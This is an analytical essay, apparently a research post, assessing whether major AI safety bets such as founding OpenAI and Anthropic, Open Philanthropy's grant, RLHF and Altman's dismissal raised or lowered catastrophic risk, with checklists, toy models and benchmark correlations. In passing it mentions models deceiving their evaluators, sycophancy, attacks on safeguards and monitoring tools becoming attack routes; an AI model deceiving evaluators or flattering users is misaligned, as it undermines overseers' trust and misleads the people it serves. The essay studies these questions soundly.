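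Another person asked whether "this decision" meant the grant or the board's use of its power to remove Altman. The November comment can be read either way, but different people made those two decisions, more than six years apart. Somebody else on the page was puzzled by cases in which gaining influence was good but a later tactical mistake made things worse. Judging the two choices separately resolves the puzzle, because buying a board seat can be sensible even if a later director uses it badly.

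Very little came to light between July and November about Open Philanthropy's choice in March 2017, and no new document showed what its staff had known or discussed. The crisis did show that a board seat can carry less power than it seems to, which matters to anyone thinking of paying for one today. But the main reasons the seat carried less power, Microsoft's investment and the employees' valuable shares, did not exist in March 2017.

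The best argument against the grant is that Open Philanthropy's published reasons left out the risk of speeding up AI. People could have made this argument from the day the grant was announced, and it was just as strong in July 2023 as in November.

### Why nobody can replay the past

Even a critic free of both biases would have to estimate what would have happened without the bet, and can't check that estimate because history happened only once. In Fischhoff's example, nobody can disprove a claim that the chance of nuclear war in the 1960s was 7 percent, or 98.6 percent, because the absence of a war rules out only an estimate of 100 percent.

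Responsibility is also hard to divide among several causes. By late 2022, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all had capable chatbots. If any one of them would soon have set off the boom, each company can claim that it made almost no difference. If a result needed several causes together, each seems responsible for the whole, because removing any one would have prevented it. Separate estimates of each cause's effect can then add up to more than the total, which was Christiano's first objection to Habryka's $10 billion figure for ChatGPT.

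Most of the effects also depended on other people's choices. At least three such choices came between DeepMind's introduction to Peter Thiel and ChatGPT: Google's purchase of DeepMind, the founding of OpenAI, and OpenAI's turn to language models. If each had an even chance once the previous one had happened, the chance in 2010 of all three happening was 1 in 8, even though the sequence looks inevitable in hindsight.

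The most important outcome is still unknown. Anthropic's founding may come to look wise if AGI goes well because the company slows down at the right moment, but it will look reckless if a race between Anthropic and its rivals ends in disaster. Either way, the founders had the same evidence in 2021.

### When three laboratories give the same excuse

This uncertainty makes it easy to excuse almost anything. *What just happened?* points out that the past could have gone in so many ways that people can nearly always find one that makes their own work look helpful. The most convenient excuse is "someone else would have done it", which fails badly when several people rely on it at once.

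Suppose three laboratories can each release a risky system. The first release adds 9 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, and further releases add nothing. Each laboratory will go ahead if it expects its own release to add less than 0.1 points. Its release adds risk only if neither of the others releases, so it has to estimate how likely that is.

| Estimated chance that each rival releases | Chance that neither rival does | Risk a laboratory expects to add | What all three do | Risk added in total |
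|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 0.09 points | Release | 9 points |
| 10% | 81% | 7.29 points | Hold back | 0 points |

In the top row, three laboratories that each expect to do almost no harm together add 9 points. Each laboratory's expectation that its rivals would release also looks correct afterwards, because they did. If all three had expected restraint, they would have held back, and that expectation would have looked correct too. Investigators who consider removing one laboratory at a time from the top row will conclude that none of them made any difference.

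The inquiry should also ask what would have happened if everyone who used the excuse had held back. In this example, risk would have been 9 points lower. One way to divide the responsibility is to suppose that the laboratories release one after another and average over every possible order. Only the first release does harm, and each laboratory comes first in a third of the orders, so each is responsible for 3 points.

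The excuse is sound when the "someone else" would act regardless of it. If a fourth laboratory with no interest in safety was certain to release its system that month, restraint by the other three would have achieved nothing. Anyone offering this excuse should be able to name that laboratory and show that it had the staff, money and plans to go ahead.

ChatGPT may be a real example, because the rival laboratories' RLHF chatbots also came from alignment researchers. Richard Ngo calls the result a "colossal coordination failure" in *What just happened?*. He expects that ChatGPT's team used this excuse to justify the launch, but he does not clearly remember their justification.

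### Three grades instead of one

A single verdict on an AI safety effort mixes up three questions that should be graded separately. The decision grade depends on what the people who made the decision knew or could easily have found out, and on how seriously they looked for ways it could do harm. The result grade compares what happened with the best estimate of what would have happened otherwise. The confidence grade reflects how much that estimate can be trusted.

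In an invented case, a foundation pays for a public contest to find ways around chatbots' safeguards. An outside reviewer warns that criminals will copy the winning methods, so the foundation makes the winners wait 90 days before publishing. It has no plan for flaws that companies haven't fixed by then. Companies fix 40 flaws, but criminals use one that is still unfixed to commit a $50 million fraud. Two months after the contest's results appear, a hobbyist publishes the same method.

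| What the grade covers | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | B | The foundation asked for criticism and acted on it, but would publish flaws that were still open |
| Result | D | The fraud was costly, and the known benefits look smaller |
| Confidence in the counterfactual | C | The hobbyist suggests that criminals gained only two months, but nobody knows what the 40 fixes prevented |

If the police recover the $50 million, the result grade rises and the decision grade stays at B. If an old email shows that the director hid a second warning, only the decision grade falls. If the hobbyist turns out to have copied the contest's winner, the result looks worse, because without the contest the method might have stayed unknown for years, but the foundation's decision is no worse.

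Grading decisions separately from outcomes also helps in judging whom to trust. Ngo argues that people who tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals can't be trusted with great power. That rule is reasonable when someone has a long run of bad results and it is clear what would have happened otherwise in each case. But Ngo is unsure whether the results were bad, so his argument has to rest on his complaint about convenient assumptions, which is a criticism of the decisions.

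### What a blameless review could add

Grading a decision requires information that outsiders rarely have. Engineers at companies such as Google collect it through blameless reviews, a practice that came from medicine and aviation. After a failure, reviewers assume that everyone meant well and acted sensibly on what they knew, and look for the conditions that led to the mistake. People speak more freely if they don't expect punishment. Google credits these reviews with reducing its outages, though it is assessing its own practice.

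Fischhoff also favors this approach because some failures are inevitable when information is poor, and he calls it unfair and self-defeating to condemn the decision-makers without improving the system they worked in. Reviewers of the OpenAI grant could ask who was supposed to argue against it, whether anyone estimated its effect on the speed of AI development, and which technical advisers had no ties to OpenAI. They would need emails and forecasts from 2017, because the Nixon study suggests that people's memories of their own predictions are unreliable.

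The method does not transfer perfectly to funders. In one online argument about the grant, someone suggested that the people responsible should lose their influence over AI safety. Another person called this scapegoating and proposed a blameless review. Someone replied that such reviews suit a company whose head can order one and act on its findings, but that no one has that authority over a major funder. A funder could still ask outsiders to review the decision, give them its records and let them publish whatever they find.

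## How often the expected sign was wrong

The people behind each of the eight bets expected it to lower the risk from advanced AI. A bet's sign has reversed if it raises that risk on balance. The table compares each expectation with the verdicts informed people now give. The last column is the confidence grade described in the previous section.

| Case | Expected effect on risk | Range of informed verdicts now | Confidence in the counterfactual |
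|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings about superintelligence, and DeepMind's start | Lower, by getting people to work on control | Helped start the race, or created the safety field | Low |
| Founding of OpenAI | Lower, by giving Google a careful rival | Large harm to modest benefit | Medium on speed, low on risk |
| Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI | Lower, through a board seat | Major blunder to the funder's best grant | Low |
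| Staged release of GPT-2 | Lower, by giving people time to prepare | Small harm to useful rehearsal | Medium |
| RLHF | Lower, as a step towards supervising stronger systems | Months of lost time to a sound bet that cost days | Low |
| Founding of Anthropic | Lower, through research and example | Large harm to large benefit, mostly still to come | Low |
| Dismissal of Sam Altman | Lower, by restoring the board's oversight | Lost the last check on him, or a fair gamble that failed | Medium |
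| "Situational Awareness" | Lower, through security and an American lead | Push towards a race to useful warning | Low |

Confidence is higher for GPT-2 because students published a close copy within six months, which limits how much good or harm OpenAI could have done by withholding the model. Confidence is also higher for Altman's dismissal because the safety-minded directors lost their seats so quickly. OpenAI very probably sped up language models, but nobody can say with much confidence whether losing time that early makes a catastrophe more likely.

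For each of the eight bets, an informed critic can reasonably argue that it raised risk. None clearly raised or lowered risk, so the number that raised it could be anything from zero to eight. The dismissal of Altman comes closest to a clear negative, because the directors lost the influence they were trying to use, but how much this matters depends on what they would have done with their votes later.

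### Why the count is not a rate

These eight bets are famous because people argue about them. A fellowship that trained twenty competent researchers attracts no critics, and neither does a forgotten workshop. Calculating how often safety bets backfire would require a list of all of them, and no such list exists.

Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, written in late 2020, lists 37 grants that the funder made at least partly for their effect on how governments and companies manage AI. Of the eight cases, only the OpenAI grant is on the list. If it did harm and the other 36 did not, the rate of harm would be under 3 percent. But nobody seems to have examined the other 36 as closely, and some kinds of harm, such as false reassurance, leave little evidence. Counting the known failures on a funder's list therefore probably understates the rate, though a count of famous controversies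 probably overstates it.

The cases also overlap heavily. Four are actions by OpenAI or its board, a fifth is a grant to OpenAI, and former employees founded Anthropic and wrote "Situational Awareness". Someone who decides the world is better off with OpenAI will therefore revise several verdicts at once.

Statisticians have a formula for how much information n related cases carry:

equivalent independent cases = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

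Here ρ is the average correlation between the cases, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.5, eight cases give about as much information as 8 ÷ 4.5, or about 1.8, independent ones. The true correlation is unknown, but two independent cases would be too few to estimate a failure rate.

### What practitioners say

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked 17 experts what big mistakes the AI safety community had made. They did not agree on an answer. Adam Gleave, who co-founded the research group FAR.AI, gave the harshest overall verdict, saying that the community's record "quite possibly has been harmful for the world".

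Most of the mistakes the experts named were missed opportunities. Nine complained that the field relied too much on abstract theory, and eight thought it was too insular. Ryan Greenblatt, who had defended the OpenAI grant, said that most people's work seemed about three times worse than it would be if they understood the situation better. He was criticizing the size of the benefit, and such work could still do some good.

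Five of the experts thought the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably bad. Daniel Filan asked what people would think if founders deeply worried about climate change had started the three biggest oil companies. Jamie Bernardi thought OpenAI might be good overall, because ChatGPT gave the public experience with AI and got policymakers interested. The experts also disagreed about campaigning for a pause in AI development. One favoured it, but three thought it was harmful. Nora Belrose argued that a pause would leave safety researchers testing their ideas on weak models, and that progress might jump when the pause ended.

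The interviewer did not raise every subject with everyone, so five out of 17 does not mean that 29 percent of experts regret the three laboratories. The interviews ended in February 2024, before "Situational Awareness" was published. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute took part, although the interviewer invited some of its staff. Its researchers have kept results secret for fear of helping AI developers, so they would probably have judged the laboratories more harshly.

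Open Philanthropy calls this problem "sign uncertainty". In 2020 it did not know whether tighter regulation in America and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk, or increase it by favouring countries with lower safety standards. It was also unsure whether faster AI progress would help by bringing economic growth and friendlier politics, or hurt by leaving too little time to prepare. It had not raised this question about speed in its published case for the OpenAI grant three years earlier.

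It also showed how uncertainty about sign reduces a grant's expected value. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000. If it also has a 20 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm, its expected value falls to 20 units, and each unit costs $50,000. The grant is still twice as likely to help as to harm, but it may no longer be worth making. A funder that looks for rare big successes can therefore tolerate many grants that achieve nothing, but far fewer that backfire. Open Philanthropy had encountered this problem more often in governance than in its grants for technical alignment research.

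In an 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin suggested odds of 60/40, and Karnofsky answered "worse than 51/49". Karnofsky added that the odds would get closer to "50+ε%", where ε is a tiny amount, as people learned about more considerations. For example, giving a government new powers is not a neutral way to keep options open, because nobody knows who will use them.

He was talking about effects on the whole future, over billions of years. By that measure, he said, even handing out bed nets against malaria would have very close to a 50/50 chance of doing good or harm. So his figure doesn't mean that almost half of safety projects raise the risk of an AI catastrophe in the next few decades.

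Karnofsky also thought that doubling all safety work would have better odds than 51/49, because the errors of many projects partly cancel out. If a thousand independent projects have effects of equal size, and each has a 51 percent chance of helping rather than harming, the chance that they help overall is about 74 percent. With ten thousand projects, it is about 98 percent. Having many projects helps much less if they share a mistaken assumption.

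### When 40 percent of bets do harm

Suppose the effects of safety bets follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and the average effect is a quarter of the spread (the standard deviation). Then

share of harmful bets = Φ(−average ÷ spread) = Φ(−0.25) ≈ 40 percent

Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point x standard deviations above its centre (below it if x is negative). This example happens to match Wiblin's 60/40. For odds of 51/49, the average would be only about one-fortieth of the spread.

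A field can do more good than harm even if 40 percent of its efforts do harm. For example, if the effects are normally distributed with a mean of 1 unit of good and a standard deviation of 4, a hundred efforts will do about 215 units of good and 115 units of harm, a net gain of 100.

The record is much less secure if the largest bets are also the most uncertain. Suppose ten of the hundred bets are large, each with an average effect of 4 units and a spread of 40. Each large bet then has a 46 percent chance of doing harm.

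| Hundred bets | Expected total | Share of bets that do harm | Chance that the total is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All small and independent | 100 | 40% | 0.6% |
| 90 small, 10 large, all independent | 130 | 41% | 16% |
| 90 small, 10 large, with the large ones rising and falling together | 130 | 41% | 37% |

Adding the large bets raises the expected total and hardly changes the share of bets that do harm, but it makes a harmful total about 25 times as likely. The ten large bets outweigh the other ninety so heavily that we can learn almost nothing about the field as a whole by counting signs. Founding OpenAI and founding Anthropic belong among the large bets, and because the two are connected, the bottom row is the closest to their situation.

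All these numbers are invented, and the bell curve is probably the wrong shape. Wiblin thought that most safety work would turn out not to matter either way, while a few decisions could matter enormously. If he is right, the total depends even more on those few decisions.

### Fields that can run trials

Medicine can better check whether its experts were wrong, because researchers test practices already in use. *A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) reviewed ten years of articles in one leading medical journal. Of the 363 articles that tested an established practice, 146 (40 percent) found it no better than a lesser treatment, 138 (38 percent) supported it, and the rest were inconclusive.

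That 40 percent matches the bell-curve example only by coincidence. It is a share of the practices that somebody chose to test, and researchers probably test the ones they already doubt. Two later reviews also counted reversals. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) found 396, and *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* found 64 in cancer journals. The rate depends heavily on the field and the denominator.

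| Articles reviewed | Reversals | Share of those testing an established practice | Share of all those testing any practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general journal, 2001–2010 | 146 | 40% | 11% |
| Three general journals, 2003–2017 | 396 | 24% | 13% |
| Cancer journals, 2009–2018 | 64 | 13% | 4% |

A medical reversal does not always mean that the expected sign was wrong. *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* applies the term to practices that are "ineffective or harmful", and Herrera-Perez and colleagues describe examples of both. Two common antidepressants worked no better than a placebo for depression in people with Alzheimer's disease. Tight stockings, which doctors used to prevent blood clots after a stroke, made almost no difference to clots (10 percent of patients with stockings had them, compared with 10.5 percent without), but 5 percent of the patients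 who wore stockings had side effects such as skin damage, compared with 1 percent of the others.

In a third trial, people on a weight-loss programme who also got a wearable activity tracker lost 3.5 kilograms in two years, while those without one lost 5.9. Anyone who looked only at the tracker group would have called the tracker a success, because that group did lose weight. Many defences of AI safety bets have no comparison group.

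An even clearer case from social policy is "Scared Straight" programmes, which take teenagers who have broken the law, or seem likely to, into prisons to meet inmates, to frighten them away from crime. Cochrane's *'Scared straight' and other juvenile awareness programs for preventing juvenile delinquency* covers nine trials with 946 participants. In the seven with usable official records, the visits multiplied the odds of offending by 1.68 (95 percent confidence interval 1.20 to 2.36). If 30 percent of teenagers would have offended without a visit, about 42 percent would offend after one.

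"Scared Straight" is a true sign reversal, which researchers could establish because they assigned teenagers to the visits more or less at random and counted later offences. But the programme is famous for backfiring, so it is no better a guide to the average social programme than OpenAI is to the average safety bet.

Even a large number of trials often fails to show whether a treatment works. *Cochrane systematic reviews as a source of information for practice and trials* examined 852 reviews published over twelve months. In 58 percent, the reviewers found too little evidence to support or reject at least one treatment. In 16 percent, they advised against a treatment or could not recommend it. The largest AI safety efforts have not been tested in trials, so it will probably remain unclear whether more of them worked.

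### Whether past surprises undermine every claimed sign

Anthony DiGiovanni, who compiled *Quotes*, doubts that anyone can justify any claim about the sign of AI safety work. He made the argument in a series of essays on "unawareness" and summarised it in June 2026 (DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*).

An action's effect on the far future depends on countless possibilities, many of which nobody has thought of. People have repeatedly discovered considerations that overturned their earlier judgements, so they should expect to discover more. They also cannot assume that the undiscovered ones cancel out, partly because people tend to notice possibilities that interest them. Suppose a project's known effects add up to +10 units, and its unknown effects could be anything from −50 to +50. The total then lies between −40 and +60, and DiGiovanni thinks choosing a point in that range is arbitrary.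 This view is more radical than Karnofsky's, because Karnofsky still thinks the odds are slightly better than even.

Richard Ngo asked whether a theory of politics and society as good as twentieth-century economics would solve the problem. DiGiovanni thought it wouldn't, because founding a movement that improves the far future is too unlike anything such a theory could be based on.

In a question session announced in *AMA*, a reader asked DiGiovanni for the clearest case in which new information had switched people from confidence in one sign to confidence in the other. He suggested campaigns to reduce beef consumption, which some campaigners turned against after realising that people might eat chicken instead. Producing the same amount of meat from chickens kills many more animals. The reader replied that this problem had been in print since at least 2007. The reader also doubted that early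 publicity about AGI had ever seemed safely positive. Bostrom had named the attention hazard in 2011, and somebody was already using it against the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2015. On this view, people had misjudged a risk they knew about.

DiGiovanni had conceded much of this in *Quotes*, where he wrote that people already knew about nearly all the ways he listed for safety work to backfire. But he argued that they knew about them only roughly. Someone who knows that publicity might be dangerous, but hasn't worked out how it could lead to a particular company and a particular race, may give the danger too little weight. He counts such cases as evidence for his argument, but almost any forecast leaves out some details, so it is hard to find a failure that would count against his argument.

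DiGiovanni also said that clear reversals are rare among people who care about the far future because few of them were confident to begin with. That is a fair point, and it fits Bostrom's cautious guess about his own work.

Another participant suggested looking at gunpowder instead of the history of one young movement. The alchemists who discovered it were looking for eternal life and could hardly have imagined modern war. The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI, however, had heard predictions of an arms race or made their own.

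DiGiovanni's argument also counts against the critics of these bets, because someone who cannot tell whether founding OpenAI made the far future better also cannot tell whether it made it worse. The argument is weaker over shorter periods. The participant who brought up gunpowder accepted that over the next 10 to 50 years, the possibilities nobody has thought of may sometimes matter little enough to ignore.

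## Warning signs and whether they were visible beforehand

Anyone planning a new safety bet has to judge it before its effects are visible. Critics of past bets repeatedly point to seven features, and a planner can check for each one in advance.

- Attractive: the action makes AI more useful or exciting, so that a developer, investor or government with no interest in safety would want the result.
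- Cost first: any harm starts at once, while most of the benefit depends on somebody using influence, or finishing further work, later.
- Permanent: the people responsible could not undo most of the effects within a year.
- Objection: someone who knew the subject argued against the action while the people responsible could still change it.
- Someone else: the case for acting fails unless others would soon have done the same thing.
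- Gain: the people deciding would get money, status or access by going ahead.
- No stopping rule: they did not say in advance what result would make them stop.

### Scoring the eight cases

In the table, 1 means a sign was clearly present, ½ that it was partly present, and 0 that it was absent. The scores count only what people knew or had said at the time. For example, they include Bostrom's work on attention hazards as a partial objection to publicising superintelligence, but exclude criticism of RLHF written after ChatGPT's release.

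| Case | Attractive | Cost first | Permanent | Objection | Someone else | Gain | No stopping rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings, and DeepMind's start | 1 | ½ | 1 | ½ | 0 | ½ | 1 | 4½ |
| Founding of OpenAI | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6½ |
| Grant to OpenAI | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 1 | ½ | 4½ |
| Staged release of GPT-2 | ½ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ | 3 |
| RLHF | 1 | ½ | 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ | 1 | 5 |
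| Founding of Anthropic | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 | 5½ |
| Dismissal of Sam Altman | 0 | 1 | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2½ |
| "Situational Awareness" | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6½ |

Many of these scores are arguable. RLHF gets 1 for attractiveness because a model that follows instructions is easier to sell, but in 2017 most researchers thought the method impractical, and a fair scorer might have given it ½. Its score for objections depends on Oliver Habryka's memory of what he said before ChatGPT. Open Philanthropy gets 1 for gain because it received a board seat, but it wanted the seat for safety reasons, so others might give it 0. OpenAI's founders get 1 for having no stopping rule, although they promised in 2018 to stop competing with any careful project that came close to AGI.

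The 0 for objections to Altman's dismissal is the most misleading score, because the directors consulted hardly anyone and so few people had a chance to object beforehand. A 0 is reassuring only if the planner has asked people who are likely to disagree.

The dismissal comes closest of the eight to a clear failure, yet it also has the lowest total, so a low total does not guarantee a good plan. Most of the signs apply to actions that contribute to AI development or reward the people who take them, and the directors' action did neither. They failed because they had not prepared for how Microsoft and their own staff would react.

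### Four bets with few accusers

The warning signs are useful only if they appear less often in safety efforts that people don't usually call harmful. One such effort is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by researchers from Google, OpenAI and two universities. It turned broad worries about AI into problems that ordinary machine-learning researchers could study, such as how to keep a cleaning robot from earning its reward without cleaning. METR tests what AI systems can do, partly to warn of dangerous abilities. Funders have also given grants for safety research at universities. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began keeping its research secret by default, for fear of helping AI developers.

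| Comparison bet | Attractive | Cost first | Permanent | Objection | Someone else | Gain | No stopping rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems* | ½ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ½ | 1 | 3 |
| METR's evaluations | ½ | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3½ |
| Academic grants | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| MIRI's secrecy | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ | 1 |

The comparison bets average 2 points and the disputed cases average 4¾. But METR's evaluations score higher than the staged release of GPT-2, and *Concrete Problems* scores the same as that release. If METR's evaluations and *Concrete Problems* were both harmless, their scores are false alarms.

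*A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* notes that people now worry about evaluations speeding up AI, as they once did about RLHF. Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and John Schulman, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, went on to lead work on GPT-3, RLHF and ChatGPT. *What just happened?* treats the paper as an early step towards the practical style of research that produced those systems, but nobody could have judged it on that basis in 2016.

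A downside that comes before the benefit is the sign that best separates the disputed cases from the comparisons, averaging 0.75 in the first group and 0.25 in the second. Attractiveness (0.81 against 0.38) and informed objections (0.56 against 0.13) also separate them fairly well. The absence of a stopping rule separates them least (0.88 against 0.63), because hardly anyone sets one. Writing one is still worthwhile, since it takes almost no effort.

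The argument that someone else would do it appears in none of the four comparison bets, but in only four of the eight disputed cases. This difference could easily be due to chance. If four of the twelve bets were picked at random, all four would be disputed cases about 14 percent of the time.

Selection bias and hindsight bias are worse problems than the small number of cases. People may have accused these eight bets of raising risk partly because they had these warning signs, in which case the signs predict accusations rather than harm. Anyone scoring the cases in 2026 is also prone to hindsight bias. A better test would give scorers the original documents with the names and outcomes removed.

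Some routes to harm do not show up in any of the seven columns. A commenter on *A brief list* pointed out that security software often gives attackers a new way in because it runs with unusual privileges. Tools that monitor or control AI could have the same weakness.

### When the most optimistic person decides

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), by Bostrom and fellow philosophers Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, gives a general reason to take objections seriously. It considers cases where several well-meaning people can each take an action that affects everyone. Each estimates the action's value separately, with some error, and goes ahead if they think it would do good. Whether the action happens therefore depends on the most optimistic person's estimate.

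Suppose the action's true value is −1, and each person's error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person has a 16 percent chance of wrongly thinking the action would do good. If five people judge independently, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 58 percent, and with ten people it is 82 percent. If three of the five had to agree before the action went ahead, the chance of it going ahead would fall to 3 percent.

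People who cannot hold a vote can set a higher threshold for acting. In this example, if each of the five acted only on an estimate above about +0.8, the chance of a mistake would return to 16 percent. If someone's colleagues could have published the same essay or funded the same laboratory but chose not to, that person should treat their restraint as evidence that acting may be a mistake.

A vote among colleagues works less well when they share the same mistake. Richard Ngo's account of people who were afraid to alienate OpenAI suggests that safety researchers voting in 2017 might have approved almost anything the company did. Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite problem, because good actions get blocked. If the action's value is +1 and any of the five can block it, there is a 58 percent chance that somebody will.

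### Tests for capability externalities

Researchers can measure whether safety work makes AI more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika propose measuring first how much a method advances a safety goal, and then how much it changes general ability, such as accuracy at recognising images.

Suppose models usually gain one point of safety for every point of accuracy. A method that adds 6 points of safety and no accuracy beats the trend by 6 points. A method that adds 6 points of safety and 5 of accuracy beats it by only 1, and the more capable model it produces could also do more damage.

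Hendrycks and Mazeika's example is anomaly detection, or noticing inputs unlike those a model has seen in training. More accurate image models are generally better at it, but some methods improve it with very little change in accuracy. Open Philanthropy was supporting Hendrycks with a fellowship at the time, so it helped fund a test for the kind of harm that its grant to OpenAI may have done.

They anticipated two of the disputes in this history. They warned that training a model on users' preferences can amount to making it smarter, because users prefer smarter models. They also rejected the idea that the team with the purest motives should race ahead of everyone else, because they doubted it could keep a large lead and thought more safety research might reduce risk more.

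Yet RLHF might have passed their test. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper reported that the training at first slightly lowered the model's scores on several standard language benchmarks. The same training made the model far more pleasant to use. Someone checking for acceleration would have to measure what customers want as well as what the model can do.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart, Hendrycks and colleagues (2024) examined the benchmarks that researchers use to measure safety. They combined the results of 12 ability tests into a single capability score for each of 26 chatbots. This score captured about 71 percent of the variation in the results. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the chatbots matched their ranking by capability score. A correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings are the same, and −100 percent means one is the reverse of the other. On every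 safety benchmark, a higher score means safer behaviour.

| What the benchmark measures | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising stronger AI | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
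| Treating social groups equally | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting computer-generated attacks on safeguards | GCG | −28.4% |
| Not just telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks they examined closely tracked models' general ability. One of these was ETHICS, which Hendrycks had helped to create. Several of the benchmarks correlate with ability about as strongly as the SAT and ACT math sections correlate with each other (81.5 percent). A company could therefore train a larger model and advertise its higher scores as progress on safety, a practice Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

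How a property is measured can matter more than which property it is. A model is well calibrated, for instance, if it is right about 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent confident. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 95.5 percent correlation with the chatbots' accuracy on a general knowledge test. Another measure, which removes the part of the Brier score that rewards accuracy, had a correlation of 20.1 percent.

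A high correlation suggests that bigger models would have improved the property anyway, so research on it may be wasted rather than harmful. It doesn't show that the research speeds up AI, and a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good. The chatbots date from 2024 or earlier, and the correlations can change. For example, Ren and colleagues think some tests of resistance to misleading inputs measured something distinct in older models but now mostly track ability.

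Capability work can come to count as safety work without anyone cheating. People tend to accept whatever a safety team or a famous safety researcher publishes as relevant to safety, and applicants have a reason to describe their projects in terms funders like. WebGPT, which was justified as work on honesty, fits this description.

### Ngo's rules for deciding

Measurements don't help much with decisions to found a company or take a job. For these, *What just happened?* proposes that people choose as though they were deciding for a much wider group. Others may copy them, and people with similar beliefs tend to make similar choices anyway. Ngo adds that people who underestimate their influence make the more serious error, because their actions matter more than they thought.

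Suppose that the first safety researcher to join an AI company does 10 units of good, and each later one does half as much good as the one before. Each also does 2 units of harm by helping the company compete. The first researcher adds a net 8 units. If ten researchers join and each expects to add as much as the first, their expectations total 80 units, but together they do about 20 units of good and 20 of harm.

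Ngo also wants people to state publicly which beliefs their decision depends on, then admit when those beliefs turn out to be false or explain why they no longer matter. A researcher might write, "I am joining because I expect this company to pause if its models start deceiving their evaluators. If it doesn't, I will resign or explain why I stayed." Ngo prefers individuals to make these statements under their own names, because no one person has to answer for a group's promise.

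Finally, Ngo thinks that improving the world sometimes requires giving up money, prestige or power. His examples are MIRI's secrecy and a researcher known as Janus, who knew about chain-of-thought prompting more than a year before it became common. This technique improves a model's answers by having it write out its reasoning first. As Ngo understands it, Janus did not publicise the technique widely for fear of accelerating AI.

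*Did the alignment community underestimate its power* replies that Ngo may be asking people to use power they don't have. If worried employees are only 5 percent of a company's staff and need to be half of it to win a dispute, they should recruit more people before they pick a fight. This is a good argument about tactics, but it doesn't answer the example of the ten researchers, who could have avoided the harm just by not joining.

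### What caution costs

In early 2023, according to comments on *What just happened?*, the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague discussed letting language models think on a scratchpad and adding software around them to improve their performance on long tasks. The group saw that these ideas would make AI more capable, so it did not write about them and returned to theory. One of its researchers says that people get "~zero credit for steps not taken", and that the group then struggled to keep staff and raise money. Its funding has improved since 2026.

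Ngo also pointed out that Daniel Kokotajlo is famous for his integrity because he joined OpenAI, left and warned the public. In Ngo's view, if Kokotajlo had been more far-sighted, he would never have joined, and few people would have heard of him. He conceded that his prestige and money came partly from working at OpenAI, and that this should make readers more sceptical of his advice.

Another commenter replied that he could probably earn ten times as much by working on capabilities, but would rather not die. The Prague researcher doubted that most people can keep turning down the higher pay. He thought their beliefs gradually shift until the well-paid job looks harmless or even helpful, and that they seldom knowingly decide to endanger everyone for money. If he is right, a written record of what someone believed before taking the job would be especially valuable.

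People who hold back an idea could publish a hash of it, a short code computed from the text that would later prove they had written it without revealing what it says. But many ideas don't work, and few people would do the writing and experiments needed to show that an idea was good after abandoning the project. Another suggestion was to take credit away from people who do harm, much as a government taxes pollution. This would need an agreed estimate of the harm, which nobody has for any of the eight cases.

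Caution can also make the science worse. Sam Marks of Anthropic argues that many questions about alignment lead to questions about capability, and that researchers who avoid capability questions will understand less about alignment. Secrecy avoids that problem but prevents others from checking or building on the work. In 2020 MIRI said that the main research effort covered by its secrecy policy had largely failed, though there is no way to know whether openness would have saved it.

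### A checklist for automating alignment research

The proposal to automate alignment research is a good test case for these warning signs. Its supporters want to train AI systems to do the work of alignment researchers, so that each generation helps make the next one safe. Ngo writes that Anthropic has pushed hard for this over the past year.

| Question to ask first | Answer for automating alignment research |
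|---|---|
| Would a developer with no interest in safety want it? | Yes. The skills it requires are very close to those needed to make AI more capable. |
| What good does it do if nobody takes the later steps? | Some, if it makes current models safer. Most of the benefit depends on how developers use it with stronger ones. |
| Could the people responsible undo it? | Only partly. They could stop using the systems, but rivals may have copied the methods. |
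| What do informed people outside the AI companies say? | Ngo counts it among past mistakes that the field is repeating, and *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* sympathises. |
| What if everyone with the same reasons did it? | Every company's research would speed up, and none might gain extra time for safety. |
| Who gains even if safety doesn't improve? | AI companies, which employ some of its main supporters. |
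| What result would stop it, and who would check? | There is no agreed answer. |

These answers are a reason for strict conditions, and perhaps for refusing, but they are not conclusive. If AI companies are going to automate their research anyway, the alternative may be that AI does the capability work while people do the safety work far too slowly. This is the "someone else" argument again, though here its defenders can name the companies and point to their plans.

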